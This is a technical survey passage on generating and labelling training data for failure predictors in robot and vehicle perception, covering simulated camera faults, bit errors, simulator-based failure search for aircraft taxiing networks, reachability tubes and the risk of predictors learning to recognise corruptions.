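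One experiment tested whether generated dirt is useful for training by training the same dirt-detecting network on different sets of images and testing it on 2,000 images with real dirt. Its accuracy was 74% after training on 8,000 real images, but only 47% after training on 8,000 generated ones. Adding flipped and contrast-adjusted copies of the real images raised accuracy to just under 80%, while adding the 8,000 generated images raised it to 92%.

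Generated dirt was thus a valuable supplement to real dirt but a poor replacement for it, even though people without experience of such images could not tell the two apart. Looking realistic is therefore a weak test of training data. The 92% may be too high, because the 2,000 test images may have shared sequences with the training images, as in the public split. That would inflate the scores of every network trained on real images.

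A dirt detector can trigger a lens washer, but it doesn't yet predict perception failures. In one of the paper's examples, a large drop covers part of the view, and the perception system still finds the bus behind it but marks the road badly. Whether that frame counts as a failure depends on which output the robot needs.

### Sensor and colour faults, and how much harm they do

Ceccarelli and Secci imitate dead pixels by setting between 1 and 500 pixels to black, and banding by overlaying dark stripes. They imitate wrong exposure by multiplying the brightness by a factor from 0, which gives a black image, to 15, which gives an almost white one. Simulated dead pixels must stay in the same positions throughout a recording. A real dead pixel would leave a small coloured smudge rather than a crisp black dot, because each point on a colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the camera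 fills in the other two colours from the neighbouring points. A developer with access to the raw sensor data can reproduce the smudge by adding the fault before the camera reconstructs the colours.

The same study measured how much each fault harms detection. It applied 130 variants of the faults to street images from KITTI and ran six car detectors on the altered images. The table gives the average precision of one of these detectors, the single-camera SqueezeDet+, which scored 89 on clean images.

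| Fault | Variants | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 36 | 88 | 78 |
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 87 | 72 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 74 | 41 |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 4 | 31 | 14 |

Most dirt barely affected the detectors' scores. Three of the four single-camera detectors scored highest on a set of dirty images, though only by a fraction of a point. Dead pixels and banding lowered scores by at most about 4 points. Colour fringes lowered them much more, although they hide nothing in the image. These fringes appear when the camera's processor fails to correct for the lens bending each colour differently. As with noise and fog, how bad an image looks poorly predicts whether the detector fails.

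The labels differ when a whole drive counts as one example. Ceccarelli and Secci also ran a camera-only driving program 2,700 times in a simulator, with 150 runs for clean images and for each of 17 faults. The program crashed 4 times with clean images and 6 times with banding. It still finished some of the straight routes with a completely black image, because nothing was in the way. A developer who labels whole runs would record those as successes despite the total loss of the image.

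Some runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. Tian and colleagues therefore run every scenario twice, with and without the fault, and attribute a failure to the fault only if the car drives safely without it. They tested Baidu's Apollo driving system, which combines cameras with a laser scanner, in 100 scenarios per fault, and used a search program to find the most dangerous settings. More than 60% of the safety violations they found also occurred with a real car. This is encouraging for simulated faults, but because the search looks for the worst settings, the results are a poor guide to how often such faults cause trouble.

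### Frozen, late and missing frames

If the camera's software hangs, it may keep delivering the last good image. The detector still finds every object in that image, and a failure predictor that looks at one image at a time cannot detect the fault, because the same image was correct a moment earlier. While the image stays frozen, the cart keeps approaching the trolley at 2 metres a second.

Possenti and colleagues inject this fault by repeating the last healthy frame for the length of a burst. To simulate late frames, they deliver an image 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames old, a delay of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at 10 frames a second. The cart would travel between 20 centimetres and 1.6 metres in that time. They also simulate lost data by cutting off the lower half of a frame.

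A blurred frame can keep its original labels, but for a frozen or late frame the developer has to compare the detector's output with where the objects are now. Copying the old labels along with the old image would score detections as correct even when the objects have since moved.

The toolkit's severity levels are mostly rules of thumb, and Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated them against damaged sensors. They advise checking any diagnosis system trained on the simulated faults against real degraded data.

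### Bit errors in the computer

The computer can make an error even when the camera works perfectly. For example, a particle from cosmic radiation can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

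Developers usually inject such errors by flipping one bit at a time. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is realistic by exposing graphics processors running neural networks to a neutron beam. The exposure was equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. One particle often corrupted many numbers, because the processor handles calculations in groups of 32 that share control circuits.

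They then used software to inject several kinds of error into the detector YOLOv3, including random values across a whole group of 32. This mixture of errors produced wrong detections at nearly the same rate as the beam. With 16-bit numbers, single bit flips produced wrong detections 3.5 times less often than the mixture, and with 32-bit numbers, 8.7 times less often. The match with the beam is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they injected errors only into images for which the beam had already caused wrong detections.

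Error-correcting memory doesn't solve the problem. With an older version of YOLO, turning it on reduced the number of silent errors, but the share of the remaining ones that changed the detections rose from 8% to 61%. Error correction repairs small errors in memory but not those that arise in the circuits that do the calculations.

*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a single failure predictor for both bit errors and damaged images. It monitors the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A harmful bit flip typically makes a few activations enormous, while noise, blur or low contrast shifts many of them slightly. The predictor summarises the distribution of each layer's activations, compares the summary with its range on fault-free images, and passes the result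 to a decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests.

Researchers tested a failure predictor by injecting faults into three object detectors and two image classifiers. For the object detectors, a fault counted as a failure only if it added a false object or made the network miss one. Across all models, the predictor caught at least 98% of the failures, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. Monitoring only two to four values per network worked nearly as well, and for the object detectors it added at most 1.6% to the running time.

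These numbers are hard to apply to a robot. The training and test data contained the same types of fault, and the numbers of faulty and fault-free cases were within a factor of two of each other, which is far from the base rate in operation. The hardware faults were also single bit flips, which the beam experiments showed to be unrealistic. This predictor, too, would miss a frozen frame, because such a frame produces normal activations.

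### Faults that a simple check catches

Many of these faults can be detected without a learned predictor. Ceccarelli and Secci note that an entirely black or white image and an unresponsive camera processor are both easy to detect. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame order to find missing or outdated frames. The cart could run these checks on every frame with very little computation.

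| Fault | Simple check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white image | Count the pixels at the lowest and highest values | Poor exposure that hides only one object |
| Missing frames | Raise an alarm if no new frame arrives in time | Frames that arrive with part of the image lost |
| Frozen frames | Compare each frame with the one before | Repeated frames that compression has slightly altered |
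| Late frames | Compare the capture time with the clock | Delays, if the software stamps frames on arrival |
| Dead pixels | Look for pixels that never change while the cart moves | Pixels that fail only now and then |
| Computer crash or invalid numbers | Use a watchdog timer and test for infinite or undefined values | Wrong numbers that look plausible |

Comparing frames works even when the cart is parked, because sensor noise makes two real images differ slightly. If the software stamps late images with a new time, the cart can compare the movement in the images with its wheel rotation.

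The last row of the table covers a large share of computer faults. In the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every network. But undefined or infinite values inside the network are a rare symptom, which Geissler and colleagues saw in fewer than 1% of their memory faults.

Simple checks only partly cover lens dirt. If the cart averages a few hundred frames while it drives, the scene blurs and the dirt remains as a fixed shape. This shows where the dirt is, but not whether the detector has missed a trolley behind it. A learned predictor is more useful for that, and for drops, condensation and poor exposure that leave part of the scene visible. The developer can therefore use most of the training examples for those faults and leave black images and frozen frames to the simple checks.

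## Producing and labelling failures in a simulator

If the warehouse cart's detector misses a trolley in an edited frame of a recording, the next frames still show the cart on the course it took that day. In a simulator, the miss leads to a wrong steering command, the cart moves, and the program renders the scene from the cart's new position, so the developer can see whether the cart recovers or hits the trolley.

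A simulator also lets the developer choose the viewpoint. If the recordings show one grey trolley in front of a grey wall from only one side, the simulator can render that scene from a thousand positions, each with exact ground truth for the labels.

Exact ground truth also helps to find the cause of a failure. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. The team collected runs in the X-Plane flight simulator in which the aircraft strayed, then repeated them with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every repeated run succeeded,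 so errors in the network's estimates had caused all of the failures.

TaxiNet also performed erratically on clear afternoons. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, so they switched off shadows in the simulator, which can't be done on a real runway, and the fluctuations disappeared.

Simulators are also useful for testing failure predictors. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) recreated several realistic perception failures in the driving simulator LGSVL and used them to compare monitors for Baidu's Apollo. Developers of robot arms similarly perturb simulated runs until the task fails.

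### Random sampling, domain randomisation and search

The developer has to decide which conditions to simulate, and this decision largely determines which failures the predictor learns.

The simplest method is to draw conditions at random from plausible ranges. Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, and simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It failed in 45% of the runs and left the runway in 9%. When failures are this common, random sampling provides plenty of varied examples.

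Random simulation works much less well when the controller is better or the cause of failure is rarer. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran 400 random simulations of another taxiing network. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline, so a predictor trained on those runs would have no failures to learn from.

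Domain randomisation makes simulated conditions more varied than real ones. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe it as training on many variants of a task, or a wide range of parameters, so that the result carries over better to the real world. For the cart, the developer might randomise the warehouse floor's colour and the lamps' positions, which makes it harder for the predictor to rely on one simulated floor texture. But many of the resulting failures come from combinations the cart will never meet, such as a purple floor under a lamp at knee height, and how often failures occur in the simulator doesn't show how often they will occur in the warehouse.

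The third option is to search for failures. Fremont and colleagues used cross-entropy sampling, which starts with random conditions and repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the conditions that produced the worst runs. They applied it to a retrained version of TaxiNet for about 1,200 runs. The table shows how the starting positions changed.

| Starting position along the runway | Share under random sampling | Share after the search |
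|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% |
| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% |
| Everywhere else | 70% | About 1% |

Another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres and interrupts its markings. The search found that weakness without any hint from the team, but a predictor trained only on its results would mostly learn to recognise runway intersections.

Retraining TaxiNet suggests that this risk is real. Fremont and colleagues took a network that succeeded in 82% of runs and retrained it with 20% more images. It succeeded in 85% of runs when the extra images were random, 82% when they came from the search, and only 73% when they all showed the intersection. A milder shift worked better, and a network trained from scratch with half of its images from the stretch around the intersection succeeded in 86% of runs. However, it did worse on the rest of the runway than the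 networks trained on random images. These results are for the perception module, but a failure predictor could easily become unbalanced in the same way.

The runs from a search also don't show how often each failure would occur in operation. The developer can correct for this by weighting each run by its probability in operation divided by its probability under the search. If aircraft in operation started equally often everywhere on the runway, a run from the 1,400–1,600 metre stretch would get a weight of 10/79, or about 0.13, and a run from "everywhere else" a weight of about 70. Only about ten of 1,000 runs would represent 70% of the runway, so the estimate would be very noisy. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) works on this problem by adapting the sampling to estimate how probable a failure is. It assumes that the perception system's output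 is the only source of randomness.

Some searches look for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Julian and colleagues used one such method, called adaptive stress testing. A program chooses a disturbance a₁, a₂, … for each camera image to maximise the product p(a₁) · p(a₂) · …, provided the aircraft ends up more than 10 metres from the centreline. Here p(a) is the assumed probability of a disturbance, which is higher for smaller ones.

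When the program could change each pixel by at most 2.7% of the brightness range, it found no failure. At 2.8%, it steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 one-second steps. At 3.5%, it found a less obvious failure, in which the aircraft turned right and then sharply left, so that it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Random pixel changes of the same size never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres off centre.

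A real camera is very unlikely to produce exactly these pixel patterns, so they make poor training examples as they stand. The developer can instead use them as clues to which ordinary images to render, such as many images of an aircraft between two dashes, or images with faded edge lines, which the program had also darkened.

Failures found by searching a simulator don't always recur in reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a simulated copy of a test track and sampled cases in which a pedestrian hesitates in front of a turning car. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. There, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. If those rates held for a training set, more than a third of its "failure"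 labels would be wrong for the real car. The same check is possible for single images. In an experiment with Microsoft's *3DB*, a tool that searches over an object's pose, background and camera effects, its developers physically rebuilt five correctly classified and five misclassified scenes for each object.

A sensible training mixture for a failure predictor takes most of its examples from random sampling, with randomised appearance, and the rest from a search for rare causes of failure. It also limits how many examples come from any one cause.

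### Finding every state that leads off the runway

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a failure predictor entirely on simulated failures. The predictor takes a single image and estimates whether a taxiing aircraft will leave the runway. Their perception module, a network from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on its right wing. The aircraft taxis at a constant 5 metres a second.

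To label the images, the team computed a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the controller will take the aircraft off the runway within a given time. A state x consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading. If F is the set of off-runway states, and ζₓ(τ) is where the aircraft will be at time τ after starting in x, the tube is

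𝒱 = {x : ζₓ(τ) ∈ F for some τ between 0 and T}

The time limit T was 8 seconds, in which the aircraft covers 40 metres.

The direct way to find the tube is to simulate a run from every possible start. Gupta and colleagues used a faster method from Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, which works backward from the runway edge. Let l(x) be the distance from the aircraft to the edge, with a minus sign if it is already off the runway. Each state then gets a value equal to the smallest distance the aircraft will reach:

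V(x) = min l(ζₓ(τ)), taken over all τ between 0 and T

The tube contains exactly the states whose value is zero or less. On one runway the edge is 10 metres from the centreline, so an aircraft 8 metres out has l = 2. If it points 20 degrees outward and the network fails to correct its heading, it drifts sideways at about 1.7 metres a second and crosses the edge after 1.2 seconds, so the starting state has a negative value and is in the tube. If the controller instead turns the aircraft back when it is half a metre from the edge, the value is 0.5 and the starting state is safe.

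The computation has four steps:

1. Divide the range of states into a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points, about 1.03 million in all.
2. At each point, render the camera image, run the network on it and record the steering command.
3. Set each point's value to its current distance from the edge.
4. Step backward in time. At each step, replace a point's value with the smaller of its own distance from the edge and the value of the state that its steering command leads to a moment later.

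The software solves a continuous-time equation, but the fourth step describes the idea. After enough steps, every point's value accounts for the whole 8 seconds.

The second step saves time because each point needs only one image, while a simulated run needs a new image at every moment. Chakraborty and Bansal's computation took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a run from every point. The computation also exposed rare failures. On one stretch of runway, the tube was unusually large, and the team found that the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once.

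The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of state variables. Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed an indoor robot, much more like the warehouse cart, whose state includes its speed and rate of turn. The analysis used about 24 million grid points and took 6.5 days, even with a coarser grid.

### Training on the labels

Gupta and colleagues computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two kinds of sky (clear and overcast). This required about 12.4 million images, one per grid point. For each condition, they picked 20,000 random states, rendered their images and labelled an image as a failure if its state was in the tube. None of these 240,000 images needed manual labelling, and training a standard image classifier on them took about an hour.

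These labels describe the outcome of the task, so an image can be labelled a failure even if the network's output for it is correct. The misleading marking may come into view a few seconds later, in which case the predictor has to predict the problem from an image that doesn't yet show it.

The team tested the predictor at 5 pm, a time of day not in the training set, on the three training runways and at two new airports. It caught between 90.3% and 97.4% of the failures. Its misses clustered near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have opposite labels. It also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

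The paper compares the tube with two other ways of identifying failures:

- **Prediction error:** An image counts as a failure if the network's estimate is off by more than a threshold. This flagged some states from which the aircraft recovered and missed others in which a small error led it off the runway.
- **Disagreement:** The team trained five copies of the network and flagged images on which their estimates differed. In some dangerous states all five were confidently wrong, and in some safe ones they disagreed.

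The results for both are maps of the flagged states, without recall figures, so they don't show how much better the new predictor is. The comparison also treats the tube as ground truth, though prediction error was never meant to reproduce it. Still, the comparison shows convincingly that a wrong estimate is different from a failed task, as Salvi and colleagues found for cars.

To test the predictor in use, the team had the aircraft slow down by 0.01 metres a second for every image flagged. In one test, this reduced the tube from 25.8% to 18.2% of the grid. The gentle braking may explain why so many failures remained, because at the 25 images a second the system can process, the aircraft would take 20 seconds to stop.

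### The later version with neural reachable tubes

Computing a separate grid for every condition takes a long time. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grids with a neural network that takes a state, a time of day and a type of sky, and returns the value V. They trained it on about a million sampled states by penalising it wherever its values broke the rule that links each state to the next. One network covers all the conditions on a runway and took about 15 hours to produce, compared with 19 for an equivalent grid. They expect to save more time on robots with more variables. A single network for all five runways didn't train reliably.

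They then trained a new failure predictor on labels from these networks, again with 240,000 images. They also tested a stricter alarm threshold, chosen to catch 99.5% of failures on images like those in the training set. At this threshold, the predictor raises an alarm whenever its estimated probability of failure exceeds about 2%. The table gives the results in percent, with clear skies before the slash and overcast skies after it.

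| Airport | In training set | Recall, Gupta and colleagues | Accuracy, Gupta and colleagues | Recall, later version | Accuracy, later version | Accuracy, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 91.5 / 92.2 | 95.9 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 96.5 | 95.3 / 96.9 | 90.5 / 94.8 |
| Atlanta | Yes | 97.4 / 95.9 | 98.2 / 98.0 | 99.4 / 99.2 | 97.5 / 98.8 | 94.3 / 97.9 |
| Eielson | Yes | 93.2 / 93.7 | 97.7 / 98.0 | 98.1 / 97.7 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 98.8 / 98.9 |
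| Newark | No | 96.3 / 94.2 | 96.3 / 96.7 | 95.3 / 96.7 | 94.9 / 95.0 | 89.0 / 91.1 |
| San Francisco | No | 90.3 / 90.6 | 89.7 / 90.6 | 99.4 / 99.7 | 84.8 / 82.1 | 72.3 / 70.1 |

Average recall rose from 93.5% to 98.0%, but the comparison is rough because the two versions used different tubes and time limits. For San Francisco, recall is nearly perfect but accuracy is low, so the predictor raises many false alarms. Neither paper reports a false alarm rate. If a quarter of the states were failures, as in the braking test on the Grant County runway, an accuracy of 70% would mean a false alarm rate of about 40%.

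The 99.5% target is statistically guaranteed only for images drawn from the same conditions as the images used to set the threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to new runways or times of day. At Newark, recall with the stricter threshold was 98.1% under clear skies.

All the runway images in both studies came from X-Plane, including those used to train the taxiing network. The only real photographs involved were probably those used to pre-train the general-purpose classifier. San Francisco and Newark were therefore new locations, but the rendering software, virtual camera and aircraft stayed the same. The studies show that the predictor can work on a new runway, though it raises false alarms, but they provide no evidence about real cameras. Gupta and colleagues left real-world tests to future work, and the later paper lists its method's need for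 a highly realistic simulator as a limitation.

### How much of the score comes from position

Many of the flagged images show the aircraft close to the runway edge. Gupta and colleagues find this unsurprising because most such states in the training set were failures. But it may mean that the predictor has partly learned to estimate position. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing outward will leave the runway however accurate the network's output is.

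One way to check is to compute the tube a second time with perfect position estimates in place of the network's, as Chakraborty and Bansal did in earlier work. States in this "ideal" tube lead to failure whatever the camera shows, so the network's errors are responsible only for failures from states that are in the actual tube but not the ideal one.

Suppose 60 of 100 failures are in the ideal tube, and the predictor catches all 60 of them and 33 of the other 40, which better vision could have prevented. Its overall recall is 93%, but its recall on the preventable failures is only 83%. The published recall figures combine the two groups, so the real split is unknown. Another useful check would be a simple classifier that receives only the aircraft's true position and heading. If it scored nearly as well as the predictor, the images would be adding little.

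Some evidence suggests that the predictor learned more than position. It flagged one view by day but correctly accepted the same view at night, when lights along the centreline help the taxiing network. It also flagged several images with misleading runway markings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such cues determine the outcome.

An alarm raised when failure is already unavoidable is correct, but it may come too late to be useful. Fremont and colleagues avoided this problem in their taxiing study by starting every run from a state in which the aircraft could still reach the centreline in time. A developer building a training set for the cart could likewise leave out starting states from which even perfect vision could not prevent a collision.

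Choosing states at random also affects the score. A taxiing aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline, but the test set covers the whole width of the runway evenly, so it contains far more edge cases, and probably far more failures, than normal operation would.

### Failures the simulator cannot represent

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of judging the whole system to driving. It presents SPARQ, a neural network that rates the safety of a car's planned manoeuvre. Road traffic contains far more kinds of objects and behaviour than a runway, so a simulator that includes everything that matters is harder to build.

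Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained in it treats an ambulance as a large white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. They call this a blind spot. In their definition, an observation o is a blind spot if at least one real situation s looks like o to the robot and the robot's usual action is unacceptable in s:

B(o) = 1 if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for some real situation s that produces o

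Here π(o) is the action the robot takes, and A is 1 if that action is unacceptable. Running more simulations cannot reveal the blind spot, because the simulator contains only the harmless version of s. A failure predictor trained in this simulator would learn to classify large white vehicles as safe.

The definition covers robots whose inputs lack the feature. A camera, however, would usually show the ambulance's lights, so a failure predictor might at least react to them as unfamiliar, even though none of its training examples would link them to a failure.

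A simulator may include a condition but represent it incompletely. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%. If they had included lower settings, they would have labelled dry images as light rain. Julian and colleagues list skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots as features of real taxiways that a controller needs to handle.

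The missing labels have to come from outside the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues get them from an "oracle", a person or better-equipped system that either corrects the robot as it acts or demonstrates the task. A single unacceptable action reveals a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can rule one out. If 1 in 50 large white vehicles is an ambulance, there is a 67% chance that 20 of them will include no ambulances. The method therefore estimates how unreliable the "safe" labels are before training a classifier. It can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the robot observes, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

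The team tested this on two simple video games. In one, the player catches falling fruit, and the "real world" was a modified version in which some fruit was harmful but looked the same to the program. The team scored the classifier using F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.99 when the oracle labelled randomly chosen situations and accepted only the best action. It scored below 0.5 when the labels came from the oracle's own demonstrations, because a skilled player avoids harmful fruit and so provides few examples of the danger.

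The corrections also often missed dangerous situations, because the oracle stepped in before the program reached them. Similarly, a safety driver who always takes over early from the warehouse cart would prevent many of the failures that the cart's predictor needs to learn from.

These experiments show how the labelling works, but they involved no cameras or robots, so they leave open how well it would work on a real robot. The indoor robot that Chakraborty and Bansal analysed drove into a glass door because its network could see the floor on the other side. They found this failure because their simulated building had a glass door. No amount of random sampling or search would have produced it in a simulator without one. Somebody has to notice that glass doors matter before a developer can know to model one or add it to recorded images with a diffusion model.

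## Training the predictor without teaching it to recognise the corruption

A corruption doesn't always make the perception module fail, so the labels have to come from the module's own mistakes. Even with correct labels, a predictor can score well by learning only to recognise the corruption.

### Labelling images by the module's mistakes

The training procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the perception module, including its weights, image size and confidence threshold, because changing any of these would change which images it gets wrong.
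2. Divide the recordings by drive into training, validation and test sets before altering anything, so that a frame and its copies stay in the same set.
3. Make altered copies, mostly at severities near the module's failure point.
4. Run the module on the clean and the altered images.
5. Compare each output with the truth, and label the image 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Record the type and severity of the alteration separately, without showing them to the predictor.
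6. Train the predictor on these labels, with extra weight on whichever label is rarer.

The module should not have trained on the images used to train the predictor, because networks make fewer mistakes on images they have already learned from. But holding images back for the predictor leaves fewer for the module. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, avoid this trade-off with cross-validation. They split the 2,975 training images of street scenes in Cityscapes into four parts, train the module on three and run it on the fourth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, which gives them errors for every image. This takes four extra training runs. The labels also come from four networks that each trained on three quarters of the data, so they only approximate the final module's errors.

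### Reading the image, the activations or the output

The predictor can read the image, the module's activations, its output, or a combination. The image shows the scene and any corruption, but not how the module responded. The output shows the response, but omits any object that a detector missed. Activations can indicate a failure even when the detector misses an object, which is why many monitors for object detectors use them, but they make the predictor specific to that network.

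Segmentation networks, which assign every pixel a class such as "road" or "person", are convenient for comparing these inputs because one image yields many thousands of right and wrong predictions.

In SynthCP, Xia and colleagues' method, a generative network draws a new street scene from the module's predicted classes. If the module has labelled a person as a pole, the new scene shows a pole where the photograph shows a person. A second network receives the photograph, the new scene and the predicted classes, and estimates which pixels have the wrong class.

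To find out how much the redrawing helps, they also trained a predictor on only the photograph and the predicted classes. They compared the two mainly by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the share of flagged pixels that are wrong, averaged over all levels of recall. Redrawing raised AUPR from 0.52 to 0.56 for errors of the segmentation network FCN-8, and from 0.49 to 0.50 for those of DeepLab-v2. AUROC barely changed. The generative network therefore improved only a little on using the photograph and the predicted classes alone.

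SynthCP also works when the module changes, because it doesn't read activations. After training on DeepLab-v2's errors, it scored an AUPR of 0.53 on FCN-8's errors, close to the 0.56 it reached after training on FCN-8's own.

In *FSNet*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) give their predictor all three inputs: the photograph, activations from the segmentation network, and four summaries of that network's output. The summaries are the predicted class, its probability, how evenly the network spread its probability over all classes, and a learned mixture of the class scores. They train the segmentation network alone for 20,000 steps, then both networks together for another 10,000. The predictor's training label for each pixel is 1 if the segmentation network misclassifies that pixel and 0 otherwise.

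FSNet was trained on Cityscapes, then tested on 500 other Cityscapes images and on 1,000 images from each of two other street datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary. With FCN-8, its AUROC was 0.94 on Cityscapes, compared with 0.93 for SynthCP, and 0.83 on BDD100K, compared with 0.77. But to catch 95% of the wrong pixels in BDD100K, FSNet also had to flag 52% of the correct ones.

FSNet's AUPR rose from 0.68 on Cityscapes to 0.72 on BDD100K, even though its AUROC fell. Rahman and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of segmentation errors in the unfamiliar images. AUPR depends on the base rate of errors, and even random guessing scores higher when more pixels are wrong, so the rise doesn't mean that the predictor became better at finding errors.

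They also retrained the predictor with one input removed at a time. The table shows the resulting AUROC.

| Input removed | FCN-8, Cityscapes | FCN-8, BDD100K | DeepLab-v2, Cityscapes | DeepLab-v2, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Photograph | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Activations | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Predicted class | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

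The predicted class mattered most, probably because it is hard to judge whether a prediction is wrong without knowing what was predicted. The activations helped with FCN-8 but made almost no difference with DeepLab-v2.

A predictor that reads only the output can be very simple. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) applies logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to regions where the segmentation network's output is uncertain. The regression uses each region's size, shape and class probabilities to estimate whether the region contains an unknown object or is a false alarm. This takes hardly any computing time, and the developer can see how much each measurement contributes. But the regression only examines regions where the network is uncertain,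 so it can't catch confident mistakes.

FSNet needs some adaptation for the warehouse cart because it trains the failure predictor and the perception module together, which changes the module. A developer who has already tested the module will usually want to keep it fixed. FSNet and SynthCP also learned from ordinary segmentation errors, without any corrupted images. Their labelling rule works just as well on corrupted images, but a predictor trained on these may learn to recognise the corruption instead of predicting failures.

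### The corruption shortcut

Suppose the module fails on 2% of 5,000 clean images and 60% of 5,000 corrupted ones, and every image is labelled correctly. The predictor learns to raise an alarm on every corrupted image and no clean ones.

| | Module fails | Module succeeds | Predictor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 100 | 4,900 | Never an alarm |
| Corrupted images | 3,000 | 2,000 | Always an alarm |

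A predictor that flags every corrupted image and no clean ones catches 3,000 of the 3,100 failures (96.8% recall) and wrongly flags 2,000 of the 6,900 successes (a 29% false alarm rate). Its accuracy is 79%, and its balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 0.84. But it catches none of the 100 failures on clean images, and it can't tell the 3,000 corrupted failures from the 2,000 corrupted successes. Its AUROC is 0.5 among the clean images alone and among the corrupted images alone, so a better threshold wouldn't fix it, though a developer who saw only the overall figures might think it would.

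In the warehouse, this predictor would raise no alarm when the detector missed the grey trolley in front of the grey wall, because the image isn't corrupted. Recognising a corruption can still be useful. If real fog made the detector fail 60% of the time, an alarm in fog would be right more often than not. But the predictor may have learned to recognise a trace left by the editing program, which real fog lacks, and it would then raise no alarm in real fog either.

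Networks easily pick up traces of how an image was produced. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained a classifier to name the image generator that had produced a picture. It was right 100% of the time, and still 98% when the researchers blended heavy noise into both the training and test images. A failure predictor could use the same kind of trace if all its failures came from a simulator or image generator and all its successes from a real camera. The developer therefore needs successes from the simulator as well.

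### Weakening the shortcut

Keeping the corrupted images on which the module succeeds is essential, and takes only some storage and training time. Without them, the predictor could raise an alarm on every corrupted image, and all of those alarms would be correct. But the example already includes 2,000 of these successes, and the shortcut still works well because failures are 30 times as common among corrupted images as among clean ones.

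Weighting can remove this difference. If clean failures, clean successes, corrupted failures and corrupted successes each get a quarter of the total weight, a predictor that only recognises the corruption is 50% accurate. In the example, each clean failure has a weight of 25 and each clean success a weight of about 0.5. However, the 100 clean failures now carry a quarter of the weight, so the predictor may memorise them. Its risk scores also become too high for normal operation, so the developer has to correct them for the base rate of failure later.

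The same problem can arise with corruption severity, because a predictor can do well by estimating only how strong the noise is. The developer can also balance failures and successes within each severity level, but this leaves fewer usable images at the extremes.

Another remedy is to pair each clean image with an altered copy. This prevents the predictor from using the scene as a shortcut, as it could if all the corrupted images came from one aisle. But the predictor can still use the corruption as a shortcut. If the 5,000 corrupted images are copies of the 5,000 clean ones, at least 2,900 pairs consist of a clean success and a corrupted failure, and the corruption alone is enough to tell the two apart.

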